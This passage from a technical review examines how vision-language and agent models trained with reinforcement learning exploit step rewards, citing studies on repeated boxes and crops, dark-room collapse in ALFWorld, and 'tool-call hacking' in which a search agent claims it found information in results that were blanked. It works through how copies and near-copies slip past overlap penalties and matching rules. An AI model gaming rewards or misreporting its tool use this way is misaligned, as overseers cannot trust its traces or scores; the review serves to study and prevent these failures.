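The agents improved despite the generic descriptions. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 out of 1 across the five kinds of task with the description reward and the turn-by-turn credit, compared with 0.76 without them. The improvement was largest in the box-pushing puzzles, from 0.61 to 0.79. The paper doesn't report how many descriptions were generic, so it is unclear whether the agents would have done even better without the generic ones.

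### Agents that settled into predictable rooms

Rewarding predictions can have much worse results. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Before each move, the model predicts what it will observe next, including where it will be and whether it will see any objects. A fixed rule compares the prediction with the game's actual response and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The step reward is the change in that score:

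r = 0.1 · (Φ now − Φ one step earlier)

With ordinary GRPO, the models stopped solving tasks altogether at all three sizes tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This happened even though the predictions can add little to the reward. The changes telescope, so they add at most 0.1 over a whole game, whereas completing the task earns 10.

Wang replayed 12 games with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 with a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed model had a consecutive repeated action rate of 0.93, compared with 0.21 for the healthy one. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per game instead of 4.6, and played until the 50-step limit without completing anything. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model, so it looked better by that measure.

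However, repetition earned reward only by making the next observation predictable. Staying put carries little risk, whereas entering a new room can lower the prediction score. Once the model predicts every observation perfectly, Φ stays at 1 and further repeats earn zero reward.

Such a small reward could dominate training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this setup, the program pools all the steps from four rollouts, up to 200 in total, and credits each step separately. If all four rollouts fail, they get the same task reward, so most of the remaining variation can come from the prediction reward. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller then changes almost nothing, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. In the experiments, the largest advantages were between 5 and 9, and the models collapsed with prediction reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

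The table gives the share of 140 games that a 4-billion-parameter model completed after training.

| Prediction reward | Calculation of advantages | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary GRPO | 42.9% |
| Yes | Ordinary GRPO | 0.7% |
| Yes | GRPO, ignoring groups in which every rollout failed | 40.7% |
| Yes | No division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No | No division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

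Either change to the calculation prevented the collapse. But the prediction reward didn't measurably help in any of these comparisons, so leaving it out would have worked at least as well. Wang also tried removing the division from a model that had already collapsed, but its success rate was zero in all 11 evaluations over the next 50 training steps. Every rollout was failing, so the task reward gave the model no better behaviour to learn from.

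Another control replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by a similar amount. The success rate towards the end of training was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any added reward, but it never got stuck at zero. The complete collapse therefore seems to require a score that the model can influence.

These experiments were far more systematic than the other reports, with 74 training runs and many predictions registered in advance. But the measurement of repetition comes from only one small model and a dozen games. The larger models also predicted perfectly, played full-length games and never succeeded, which suggests similar behaviour. The results don't apply to every training method. A run with proximal policy optimization, which doesn't divide by the spread of a group's rewards, completed 37.5% of its tasks late in training. *VAGEN* also used a form of that algorithm,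 which may be why its agents kept improving despite a reward for predictions.

### What gets noticed and reported

Without being asked to, models repeated themselves in critiques, terminal commands and moves in a text game, and more loosely in descriptions of images, so repetition isn't specific to mathematics or to one kind of output.

These four cases are less informative about fixed rules like LAT's, because none is a clear example of a fixed rule that accepts the same item repeatedly. The critique model, the software agents and the visual agents all had a language model involved in the scoring, and its misjudgements may explain why repetition or generic text was rewarded. The prediction reward was a fixed rule, but it did not reward copies.

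The cases also cannot show how common the exploit is. Researchers who look for repetition and find none have little reason to write about it, and nobody knows how many training runs have used comparable rewards. All four reports come from research projects, not from companies describing their commercial products.

The reported cases probably also differ from those that nobody noticed. The critique model's outputs were enormous and its outcome reward fell, while the collapsed game-playing models failed every task. A document model that cites the same good box at each of three steps can still give the right answer in an output of normal length, so the usual training curves would show no problem. Someone would have to compare the boxes to find the repetition.

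## Whether trained models use the regions they list

Comparing the boxes would show that a model repeats itself, but not whether the repetition does any harm. Repetition could do harm in three ways. The model may miss evidence that a later step needs and answer wrongly. It may answer correctly but list regions that don't show a reader where the answer came from. Or it may get no better at finding other regions, because training keeps rewarding the same one.

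None of the studies in this section compared answers that repeat a region with answers that don't, so they don't measure these harms for repetition itself. They test a closely related question, whether the regions affect the model's answers at all. If the regions have no effect, repeating one is unlikely to make an answer wrong.

### Written boxes and crops

LAT's boxes are only text. The model receives the whole page before it writes anything, so repeating a box doesn't reduce what it can see. Other models write a box and use a crop tool, which returns that region of the image as a new, more detailed picture. With this tool, a repeated box returns nothing new, so missed evidence is a more serious risk with crops than with written boxes.

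*iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with image regions to ordinary reasoning in words, using two models trained to reason with regions. DeepEyes makes crops, and TreeVGR only writes boxes. With prompts that made them do neither, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 74.1% to 75.1% for DeepEyes and from 74.7% to 75.7% for TreeVGR. However, DeepEyes did a point better with crops on V*, a test of finding small details in large images.

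The researchers then drew reference boxes by hand for a benchmark of very large images and grouped the questions by how well each model's boxes matched them. Crops helped DeepEyes when the IoU was above 0.5 and hurt it when they were poor. TreeVGR did worse with written boxes at every IoU level. Unlike an accurate written box, an accurate crop apparently gives the model information it lacked. The researchers suspect that having to produce coordinates distracts the model from the question, but they didn't test this separately.

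Their own models don't always do better with several crops than with one. On three high-resolution benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.1% without crops. Adding a separate crop for each region it had marked lowered the average to 83.7%, while adding one large crop that enclosed all the regions raised it to 85.3%. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose from 80.1% to 81.6% with either method.

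Since LAT only writes its boxes, repetition probably causes few wrong answers. Answer accuracy fell only slightly when its ablation removed the step reward, which is consistent with this.

### How often models miss the evidence

Missed evidence is common with crops. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a crop tool and rewarded only correct answers. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training. If accuracy rises just as fast without the tool, the model has improved in general rather than in its use of crops.

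They expressed this as a share. The tool-free change is how far accuracy without the tool has moved since the start of training. The tool effect is how far the gap between the two accuracies has moved. They added up the sizes of both over the whole of training:

tool share = tool effect ÷ (tool-free change + tool effect)

The share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change had little to do with crops. Training without a tool also produced nearly the same tool-free accuracy (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

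To see what went wrong in the remaining failures, the researchers looked at 370 questions from three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL had failed all of them without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed them with it. In 271 cases it made no crop. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of these and judged that 82 clearly needed one. They also labelled all 99 cases with a crop:

| Problem | Cases |
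|---|---|
| The crop showed the wrong region | 52 |
| The crop showed enough to answer, but the answer was wrong | 37 |
| The crop showed the right region, but the target was still too small or unclear | 10 |

If the sample of 100 is typical, the model never cropped the right region in about 274 of the 370 cases, or three quarters. This is good evidence that the model misses relevant regions, but not that it repeats crops, because the labels don't distinguish a repeated crop from any other wrong one. Most of these failures also involved no crop at all, so a rule against repeated crops wouldn't prevent them.

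### More crops of the same place

Rewarding a model for cropping makes it crop more, but not necessarily search more widely. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already crop, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. It tested the model on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions of that kind, on which Mini-o3 had scored 54.5% before this training.

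| Training | Accuracy | Outputs with a crop, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 59.2% | 20% to 2% |
| The same, with crops forbidden | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for a correct answer with a crop | 59.9% | 20% to 100% |
| Entropy term | 62.9% | 20% to 3% |
| Entropy term, with crops forbidden | 57.8% | 0% |

When the reward depended only on answers, the model almost stopped cropping while its accuracy rose. Adding the bonus made it crop every time but raised accuracy by only a further 0.7 points.

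Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per training question from checkpoints at step 40 of training to see which regions the models cropped. The model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one without, but the mean IoU between two crops for the same question was almost identical, at 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without. The crops also matched the nouns in the question about equally well. For a question about whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby, the crops from the model without the bonus cluster around the man's upper body.

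Nearly all the pairs behind these figures come from different rollouts, so the figures do not show repetition within a rollout. Even if every rollout contained three crops, only 1.3% of the pairs would come from the same rollout. A model that crops the man once in each of 50 rollouts gets a high mean IoU without repeating a crop within any of them, and it is right to do so if the man is all that matters. The bonus is the same for one crop as for five, so it gives the model no reason to make a second. Kim and colleagues measured a narrow search during training, which should be classed with stalled learning.

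Kim and colleagues' remedy is an entropy term in the training objective. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When average entropy falls below a target of 0.9, the objective rewards higher entropy, with a weight of 0.03 times the shortfall. The term lowered the mean IoU between crops to 0.494 without making them less relevant to the question, and accuracy reached 62.9%. Using it for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5%. The term brought no gain when crops were forbidden, so the benefit seems to depend on having crops available during training. The finished model rarely makes any crops, and Kim and colleagues compare them to scaffolding.

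The 62.9% is the model's best score during the run, on the same benchmark that the table reports, so it may be slightly too high. Still, the 3.7-point gain is large compared with the standard error of about 0.7. The 1.1-point drop from forbidding crops under the ordinary reward is much less certain, and Ma and colleagues found almost no such drop in their own comparison. The entropy term also made the model's written reasoning more varied, so the wider crops may not explain the whole gain.

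The model also did better on CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, scoring 78.8% compared with 77.6% before training and 76.7% after training on answers alone. Training with the crop bonus made the model worse at this related task, lowering its score to 74.5%.

### Evidence that has no effect on the answer

A trace can be empty even if every region in it is different. One way to check is to change the evidence and see whether the output changes. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter model that locates objects from a description. The model draws a box, sees it in red on the image, and revises it twice. Before the first revision, the researchers replaced the red box with the correct one or with a mirror image of the correct one. These are the results after imitation training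 and reinforcement learning:

| Red box on the image | IoU of the revised box with the correct box | IoU of the revised box with the red box |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own first box | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| The correct box | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The correct box, mirrored | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Showing the model the correct answer improved its revision by only 0.01. The mirrored box made the revision somewhat worse, but the model didn't follow that box either. The red box evidently disrupts the model's revision without giving it useful information, so the second step doesn't check the first.

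The top row is a rare measurement of repetition within one answer. When the model saw its first box drawn on the image, its second box had an average IoU of 0.89 with the first, far above LAT's cap of 0.5. Repetition was still the better choice here, because the first box was correct 79.4% of the time and the last one only 73.9%, counting an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct. Tripathy and Krishnan also report that reinforcement learning without prior imitation training ended in copies of the first box. Their reward depended on the final box and, to a small extent, on valid formatting, so it did not reward copying itself. Copying was a safe way to keep a good first answer, so repeated boxes alone do not prove reward hacking.

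The crops that help a model can also be hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues collected cases where a crop turned a wrong answer into a right one, and had two PhD students and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the crop made sense as a reason. The human and AI judgements agreed that it did in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL, but in 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. This count is strict because it requires agreement, but some of Qwen2.5-VL's crops probably helped for reasons a reader couldn't follow.

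Search agents have a similar problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call it tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes well-formed calls to its tools and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. After they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. A search returns titles, addresses and short excerpts, so the agent seldom read the pages. Each search may have used a different query, so this isn't necessarily repetition.

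*Proof-of-Use* reports a more revealing test, which replaced the content of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next point. The paper prints one such case and describes the pattern as consistent, but does not report how often it occurs.

The same idea can serve as a reward. After each search, the agent trained by Ma and colleagues states whether the results were helpful, "yes" or "no", and cites the ones it used. If it said "yes", the training program sometimes replaces the cited texts with unrelated ones and rewards the agent by how far the probability of a "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent said "no", the program inserts a plausible text and rewards a rise in that probability. This tests only the agent's judgment of the results, so an agent could judge relevance perfectly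 and still answer from memory. A separate reward, in which another language model checks whether the citations support the answer, partly addresses this.

None of these studies tested the traces with people who had to check an answer, so it is unknown how much an empty trace hinders a reader.

### Higher scores without better search

Of the three harms, stalled learning has the strongest evidence, although the best experiment on it did not involve boxes. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers and valid formatting. In one version, they replaced every training image with a plain grey one. They tested all versions on the real images.

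The model scored 17.5% before training. Training with real images added 23.8 points, and training with grey images added 12.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from real images. Much of the improvement on a visual benchmark can therefore come from training that doesn't teach the model to use images.

In longer runs, the smaller model got worse at reading plots. Ye and colleagues trained it for 400 steps with real images, this time also updating the part of the network that processes images. They tested whether it could find a named point on a plot and read its coordinates. Each test item has two plots that differ in one fact, so the same question has a different correct answer for each, and the model has to get both right. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer scores zero. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry problems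 rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

This resembles LAT's ungated training, where a rising step score hid falling accuracy, except that here the answers improved while the search for evidence declined. The reward gave no credit for intermediate steps, so repetition can't be the cause. Search can stall or decline simply because the reward doesn't require it.

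Ye and colleagues then changed the questions but kept the same kind of reward. A new question might ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming it, so the model has to find the point first. On plots with 20 points, more than it had seen in training, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5%. Models trained on grey images had gained almost nothing by step 30, when the researchers compared the models. Adding a caption that revealed the answer to the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

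The plots are artificial and much simpler than documents, but the experiment suggests that training on questions a model can't answer without finding the evidence could be an alternative to rewarding a model for the regions it lists. For a document model, these would be questions whose answers need several regions.

### A benchmark that penalises repeated pictures

Evaluation scores can have the same flaw as step rewards. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems, mostly in engineering and physics. Its reference solutions contain an average of 3.3 picture steps, with boxes around the important details. For models that can draw pictures as part of their reasoning, an encoder compares these details with patches of every picture the model drew. The coverage C is the average of the best match for each reference step.

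A single generic diagram could match every reference step fairly well, and C would then be as high as for a full sequence of drawings. To discourage this, the benchmark's designers reduce the score when the same picture is the best match for several steps:

score = C · (1 − λ · (1 − D))

D is the number of different pictures that are the best match for at least one reference step, divided by the number of reference steps. The weight λ is 0.2.

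Suppose a solution has three picture steps and one generic picture matches each of them at 0.60. Then D is 1/3, and the score is 0.60 × (1 − 0.2 × 2/3) = 0.52. Three separate drawings that match their steps at 0.50 have a D of 1 and score 0.50. The generic picture still scores higher, and with λ at 0.2 the penalty can never remove more than a fifth of its coverage. The penalty also counts pictures without comparing them, so three slightly different copies of one diagram would avoid it if each were the best match for a different step.

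The results suggest that generic pictures earn substantial credit. Janus-Pro, an open model, answered only 0.37% of the text-answer problems correctly but scored 53.2 out of 100 on the picture steps. The highest score was 64.1, by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. OmniGen2, another open model, scored about the same on picture steps whether its answer was right (58.8) or wrong (59.3), although it gave only about nine right answers. The published results don't include scores without the penalty, so it isn't clear how often models repeated a picture.

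### Telling harmless repetition from harmful

A correct answer may need only one region, as with most of LAT's questions. Making a model cite a second region for such a question adds nothing useful, and with a crop tool it can do harm, as DeepEyes' poor crops did. The model that revised its own boxes would have done better if it had left them unchanged. Counting repeated boxes is therefore not enough to tell whether the repetition matters, because the count doesn't show what the question required.

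The paired images that Ye and colleagues used suggest a way to find out. Suppose a question asks for a company's revenue in dollars. A table gives the figure, and a note elsewhere on the page explains whether the amounts are in thousands or millions. The researcher makes a second version of the page in which only the note differs. Now suppose the model cites the table at every step on both pages:

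- If it answers both versions correctly, it read the note without citing it. The answer is sound, but the trace is incomplete.
- If it gives the same answer to both, it missed the note.
- If the question asks only for the number printed in the table, the note is irrelevant and the repetition costs the reader nothing but time.

Testing a third version of the page, with a change that shouldn't affect the answer, would help identify models that react to any change.

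To test whether a model uses the regions it lists, a researcher could stop it partway through an answer, replace its second region with either a copy of the first or the region needed to answer the question, and let it finish. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the region. Simply comparing the accuracy of repetitive and varied answers would not isolate this effect, because a model may repeat itself more often on hard questions. The replacement changes what a model with a crop tool sees, but it changes only the text for a model like LAT, so a small effect there would confirm that the listed regions matter mainly to readers.

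To test whether repetition stalls learning, researchers would need to train models with and without a rule against it, using several random seeds for each. They should measure the share of necessary regions that each model finds on new pages, scored against reference boxes rather than by the reward. To measure how much repeated regions hinder people checking a model's answers, researchers could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with repeated regions and some with distinct ones, and record how many errors they catch and how long they take.

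## Limits on overlap and rules that count each region once

A designer can stop rewarding repetition without knowing how much harm it does. The simplest constraints, such as LAT's overlap cap, compare the model's regions with one another and need no reference boxes. Others compare the regions with references and are meant to count each reference only once. The formulas show how copies can evade most of these rules.

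### Highest, mean and consecutive overlap

LAT's cap uses the highest IoU between any two boxes and withholds half a point if it exceeds 0.5. Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLM*, use the mean instead. Their model, which has 4 billion parameters, writes "looks" into its reasoning, each with a target, a box and a description of what the box contains. A correct answer earns 1.5 points if it comes with at least one valid look and 0.7 if it doesn't. They expected this to encourage many redundant looks at large, overlapping regions, so they deduct

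penalty = 0.15 × mean IoU over all pairs of boxes

and another 0.15 if the model looks eleven times or more.

Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, compare only neighbouring regions. They trained a model to find buttons and other elements on screenshots. It can make up to three crops, which a tool returns enlarged, before it gives the coordinates of a point. If the point is inside the target's box, the crops earn a score:

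score = best IoU with the target − repetition − regression − 0.05 × number of crops

The repetition term is 0.2 for each crop whose IoU with the previous crop is above 0.9, up to a total of 0.4. The regression term is 0.2 if the last crop overlaps the target less than the first did. The score can't go below 0, and it has a weight of 0.3 in the total reward.

The table applies the three tests to the same invented outputs. A, B, C and D are separate regions of equal size.

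| Boxes, in order | Highest IoU | Mean IoU | Consecutive pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, then A moved sideways by a third of its width, twice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, then half of A, then a quarter of A, each inside the last | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 |

In the second row, five boxes form ten pairs, of which only one is identical, so the mean is 0.1 and the deduction in GazeVLM would be 0.015. Two identical boxes on their own bring a deduction of 0.15. Adding a third box that overlaps neither reduces it to 0.05, and adding eight such boxes, for a total below the limit of eleven, reduces it to about 0.003. Using the mean therefore gives a model that repeats a box an incentive to scatter others as well.

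Adding other boxes can't lower the highest IoU, but once one pair exceeds LAT's limit, the model loses the half point and more copies add no further penalty. The consecutive test misses every copy that doesn't directly follow its original. With three crops, a model can go from A to B and back to A without a repetition penalty. It also avoids the regression term, because the last crop is the same as the first.

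### Near-copies that stay within the limit

A model can also pass a test with a fixed limit by changing its boxes slightly. If one of two equal boxes is moved sideways by a fraction d of their width, their IoU is

IoU = (1 − d) ÷ (1 + d)

At d = 1/3 this is exactly 0.5, which LAT's cap allows. A diagonal move reaches the same value with a shift of about 18% of the width and 18% of the height. In the fourth row of the table, all three boxes share a strip a third of a box wide. If the number that answers the question lies in that strip, the model has cited the same evidence three times and kept the full reward.

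The cap allows each box to have half the area of the last, with sides about 71% as long. A model could shrink its boxes this way around a single word, and the result would look like the gradual search LAT was designed to encourage, even if the first box already contained everything needed for the answer.

The limit of 0.9 in the screen study is much easier to avoid, because moving a copy sideways by just over 5% of its width is enough, or 22 pixels for a crop 400 pixels wide. Lower limits catch more of these near-copies but also rule out more useful neighbours. At a limit of 0.2, equal boxes would have to be offset by at least two thirds of their width, and a box inside another could cover at most a fifth of the larger box's area. The mean has no threshold, so moving a copy by a third of its width halves its contribution to the penalty but doesn't remove it.

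A model can drift into near-copies without planning to evade the limit, because a copy just inside the limit earns more reward than one just outside it. None of the papers on these three systems reports a search for near-copies, but such a shift can happen, since the mathematics model switched to near-synonyms under a filter for exact repeats.

### What a copy gains without the penalty

In GazeVLM, one valid look earns the full 1.5 points, so a second look adds nothing to that score, even if it is useful. A smaller bonus depends on the share of valid boxes, not their number. Copying a look would therefore bring no extra reward even without the overlap penalty, which only subtracts a small amount. Extra looks increase the reward only when they help the model find the answer.

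The safest output under this reward is a single look, which presumably avoids the overlap penalty because there are no pairs to compare. Ebouky and colleagues selected training examples that favoured two or three looks in different places, but the finished model averaged only 1.19 looks per answer on two sets of high-resolution images. The reward may have caused the drop, but many of the questions may also need only one look, and there is no run without the penalty for comparison.

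The penalty's size matters less than it seems to, because GazeVLM's training divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight rollouts tie in every other respect and one contains the single duplicate pair from the table, that rollout's deduction of 0.015 gives it an advantage of −2.65. But if some answers are wrong, the 1.7-point gap between a right and a wrong answer with a valid look far outweighs the deduction. Like LAT's cap, the penalty should have most effect on questions the model already answers reliably.

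Yao and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so their deductions stay small. For an exact copy, they deduct 0.2 for repetition and 0.05 for the extra crop, a total of 0.075 after weighting, compared with 1 point for finding the target. The repetition term hardly changes which outputs earn the most reward. Only the best crop counts, so an exact copy gains nothing. A near-copy can gain a little, but if two crops have an IoU above 0.9, their overlaps with any target differ by less than 0.1. After the 0.05 deduction for the extra crop, the possible gain is less than 0.05, even without the repetition term.

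That term also has no effect when the target is small. If an icon fills 5% of a crop, their IoU is 0.05, and the penalty for one crop already reduces the score to 0, so further copies can't lower it. Yao and colleagues add a bonus of 0.2 for small targets, which the model can earn with any one crop that contains the target's centre, and copies don't reduce that either. The only remaining deterrent to copies is a language-model critic that judges, among other things, whether the written reasoning is concise and makes progress.

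Counting only the best crop suits a task with one target, but it would work less well for a document question that needs several pieces of evidence, because a crop of the second piece would earn no more than a duplicate crop of the first.

The published ablations provide little evidence about these penalties. Adding the whole crop score to a reward for correct answers and formatting raised accuracy from 79.19% to 79.25% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements on screenshots. On PerceptionBench, which has 3,000 questions about other kinds of images, accuracy rose from 40.87% to 41.63%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 0.9 points. The full reward, with the bonus and the critic, reached 80.39% and 45.07%. No run removes the repetition term alone, and the paper doesn't report the number of repeated crops.

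### Too many boxes and too few references

If the training data contains reference boxes for all the relevant objects, the reward can measure how many of them the model found. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, trained TreeVGR this way. Its box reward has two parts:

R(boxes) = ½ · (recall + precision)

recall = average, over the reference boxes, of the highest IoU with any of the model's boxes

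precision = average, over the model's boxes, of the highest IoU with any reference box

Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for recall tends to list every possible box, much as the critique model listed arguments. The precision term lowers the reward when boxes match nothing.

They trained versions with different box rewards. All versions started from the same checkpoint and were also rewarded for correct answers and formatting. The table gives the results on their own benchmark of 405 questions about small objects in crowded photographs.

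| Box reward | Correct answers | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 27.2 |
| Recall only | 0.0% | 78.3 |
| Precision only | 45.4% | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.4% | 44.0 |

The recall-only model listed boxes until it reached its output limit and never gave an answer. Yet it had by far the highest mean IoU, so that measure evidently ignores surplus boxes too. This behavior did not maximize the reward, because the same list followed by a correct answer would have scored higher. Perhaps each extra box raised the reward slightly during training, and the model kept adding boxes after this stopped being true.

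Wang and colleagues describe this as a repetition problem, but the failure they report is a list of candidates. The precision term doesn't stop literal copies. Every copy of a correct box has the same high IoU with the same reference, so three copies have a precision of 1, just like one. Copies can also raise the reward. Suppose a model draws one correct box and one that matches nothing, for a precision of 0.5. Two more copies of the correct box raise it to 0.75. If the model instead draws two imperfect boxes, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.6, repeating the better one raises the average from 0.75 towards 0.9. A model's boxes are rarely all equally accurate, so repeating the best one almost always increases the reward.

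Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did see literal copies in *VLM-R1*, whose training system LAT's code builds on. In one task, the model received descriptions of several objects, some of them absent from the image, and had to draw a box around every match. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detection. The model learned to output far too many boxes, including correct and incorrect ones with identical coordinates, and its reward remained fairly high.

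Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to the scoring software, which leaves out any category with no reference box in the image, so a guess at an absent object doesn't lower the score. The way mAP treats order may also explain why copies carried little penalty. mAP is calculated by going down the list of boxes and taking the precision at each point where another reference box is matched, so surplus boxes after the last match don't lower it.

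Their fix multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

R = min(1, number of reference boxes ÷ number of predicted boxes) × mAP

The 3-billion-parameter model was tested on part of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Precision and recall are calculated here by counting matched boxes instead of averaging IoUs.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
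| None | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| mAP as the reward | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| mAP with the new factor | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

Training with the plain reward made the model worse. Adding the new factor nearly doubled its mAP. Shen and colleagues warn that penalising surplus boxes can make a model too cautious, but recall rose above the untrained model's at all three sizes they tried. These two training runs differ only in the reward, so they give much better evidence for a limit on surplus boxes than the screen study does for its repetition term. They don't show how much of the damage came from copies and how much from guesses at absent objects.

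### One match for each reference

Matching rules deal with copies directly, by allowing each reference to pair with only one of the model's boxes. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VideoSeg-R1*, use such a rule for a model that finds objects in videos from a written description. They took it from VisionReasoner, an earlier system. With N reference boxes and K predicted boxes, a standard algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing, and every pair with an IoU above 0.5 earns

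1 ÷ max(N, K)

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, use a different denominator for spot-the-difference puzzles, in which their model marks all the differences between two pictures. The program sorts the possible pairs by IoU, takes the best, removes both of its boxes from the list and continues until no pair remains above a threshold. The reward is

R = 2 × (sum of IoU^α over the pairs) ÷ (N + K)

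where the exponent α reduces the credit for poor matches.

The table compares the four rules on an image with two reference boxes. A "right" box matches one of them perfectly, and a "wrong" box matches neither. For mAP, the right boxes are ranked first. One right box for each object would earn 1 under every rule.

| Rule | Right box once | Right box twice | Right box three times | Right box once, one wrong | Right box three times, one wrong |
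|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| VLM-R1 and VideoSeg-R1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| EviRover | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Only TreeVGR's reward rises when the model repeats a box. In VLM-R1 and VideoSeg-R1, a second copy doesn't lower the reward, because it takes the place of the box that the model failed to find. This loophole is probably harmless because the model has more to gain from guessing than from copying. A wrong guess wouldn't lower the reward either, and a correct one would double it.

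EviRover's rule lowers the reward for every surplus box, including the first. A model that has found one of two differences earns 0.67 by stopping there. A guess at the other earns 1 if it is right and 0.50 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above one third. The larger-count rule therefore encourages complete answers, while EviRover's encourages the model to leave out uncertain boxes. The better rule depends on how much trouble a wrong box causes the user.

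EviRover's method has a small flaw in that taking the best pair first can miss the pairing with the highest total IoU. Suppose box 1 has an IoU of 0.8 with reference A and 0.7 with reference B, while box 2 has 0.7 with A and too little overlap with B to count. EviRover matches box 1 to A and leaves box 2 unmatched, for a total of 0.8. Matching box 1 to B and box 2 to A would give 1.4. VideoSeg-R1 avoids this problem by choosing the best overall pairing. Neither method counts a copy twice.

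One-to-one matching blocks repetition only in the reward terms that use it. VideoSeg-R1's model also marks a point just outside each object to separate it from the background. Each of these K points earns 1 ÷ K if it lies within 40 pixels of any target without touching it. Because points aren't paired with targets, a model with two objects to mark could give the same valid point for both and receive full credit. Xu and colleagues also reward reasoning whose sentences don't repeat, but paraphrases would satisfy that rule.

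Neither Xu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues compared their matching rule with a simpler one, so the main argument for it is the arithmetic. Both apply it to final answers, for which references are available.

### Video segments that earn credit at every step

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TimeThink*, have references for intermediate steps, but they don't match them one to one. Their model answers questions about videos, and its reasoning steps cite intervals of time. A larger model rated how relevant each short clip was to the question and its answer, and the clips with high ratings became reference segments. This produced about 20,000 training examples without annotation by hand. The reward for a step is

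R(step) = highest IoU between the cited interval and any reference segment

IoU here measures overlap in duration instead of area. Li and colleagues point out that the model can't earn more by citing very long intervals, because these lower the IoU. But the formula doesn't take earlier steps into account, so the model can repeat an interval with an IoU of 0.8 and earn 0.8 each time.

The training method doesn't simply add these rewards up. It first normalises them across all the rollouts for a question, as *DeepSeekMath* did. Half of the result goes to the tokens of each step, on top of the usual advantage for the answer and format. Suppose a question has three reference segments and two rollouts answer it correctly. One finds all three segments with IoUs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The other cites the first segment three times, at 0.8 each. The six scores have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation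 of about 0.23, which leads to these additions:

| Rollout | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different segments | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| One segment three times | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Training reinforces both copies and discourages searching for the other two segments, even though that search found relevant evidence. The problem is worse if later evidence is harder to find, as it often is.

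The main experiments don't measure repeated intervals, so it is unknown whether this happened. In runs with shorter video inputs, the step reward raised the score for locating described events from 49.3 to 54.3 on Charades-STA, a collection of home videos, and improved results on three broader benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The researchers also tried two other step rewards. One gave 1 point above a fixed IoU and nothing below it, and reached 51.1 on the same test. The other averaged the IoU over all the reference segments and reached 52.9. Li and colleagues report that averaging led to very long, exhaustive outputs, because it lowered a step's score for every segment the step left out.

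The model may have had limited opportunity to develop the exploit, because the step reward applied mainly in the first of two training stages and the second relied on rewards for the result. Events on Charades-STA also come one at a time, so a model that returned to the same interval at every step could still do well.

### When a second look is useful

One objection to all these constraints is that careful people look at things twice. They do so when they notice that they have the wrong place or have cut off part of what they need, or when they need another figure from a table. A penalty for overlap might train a model not to do this.

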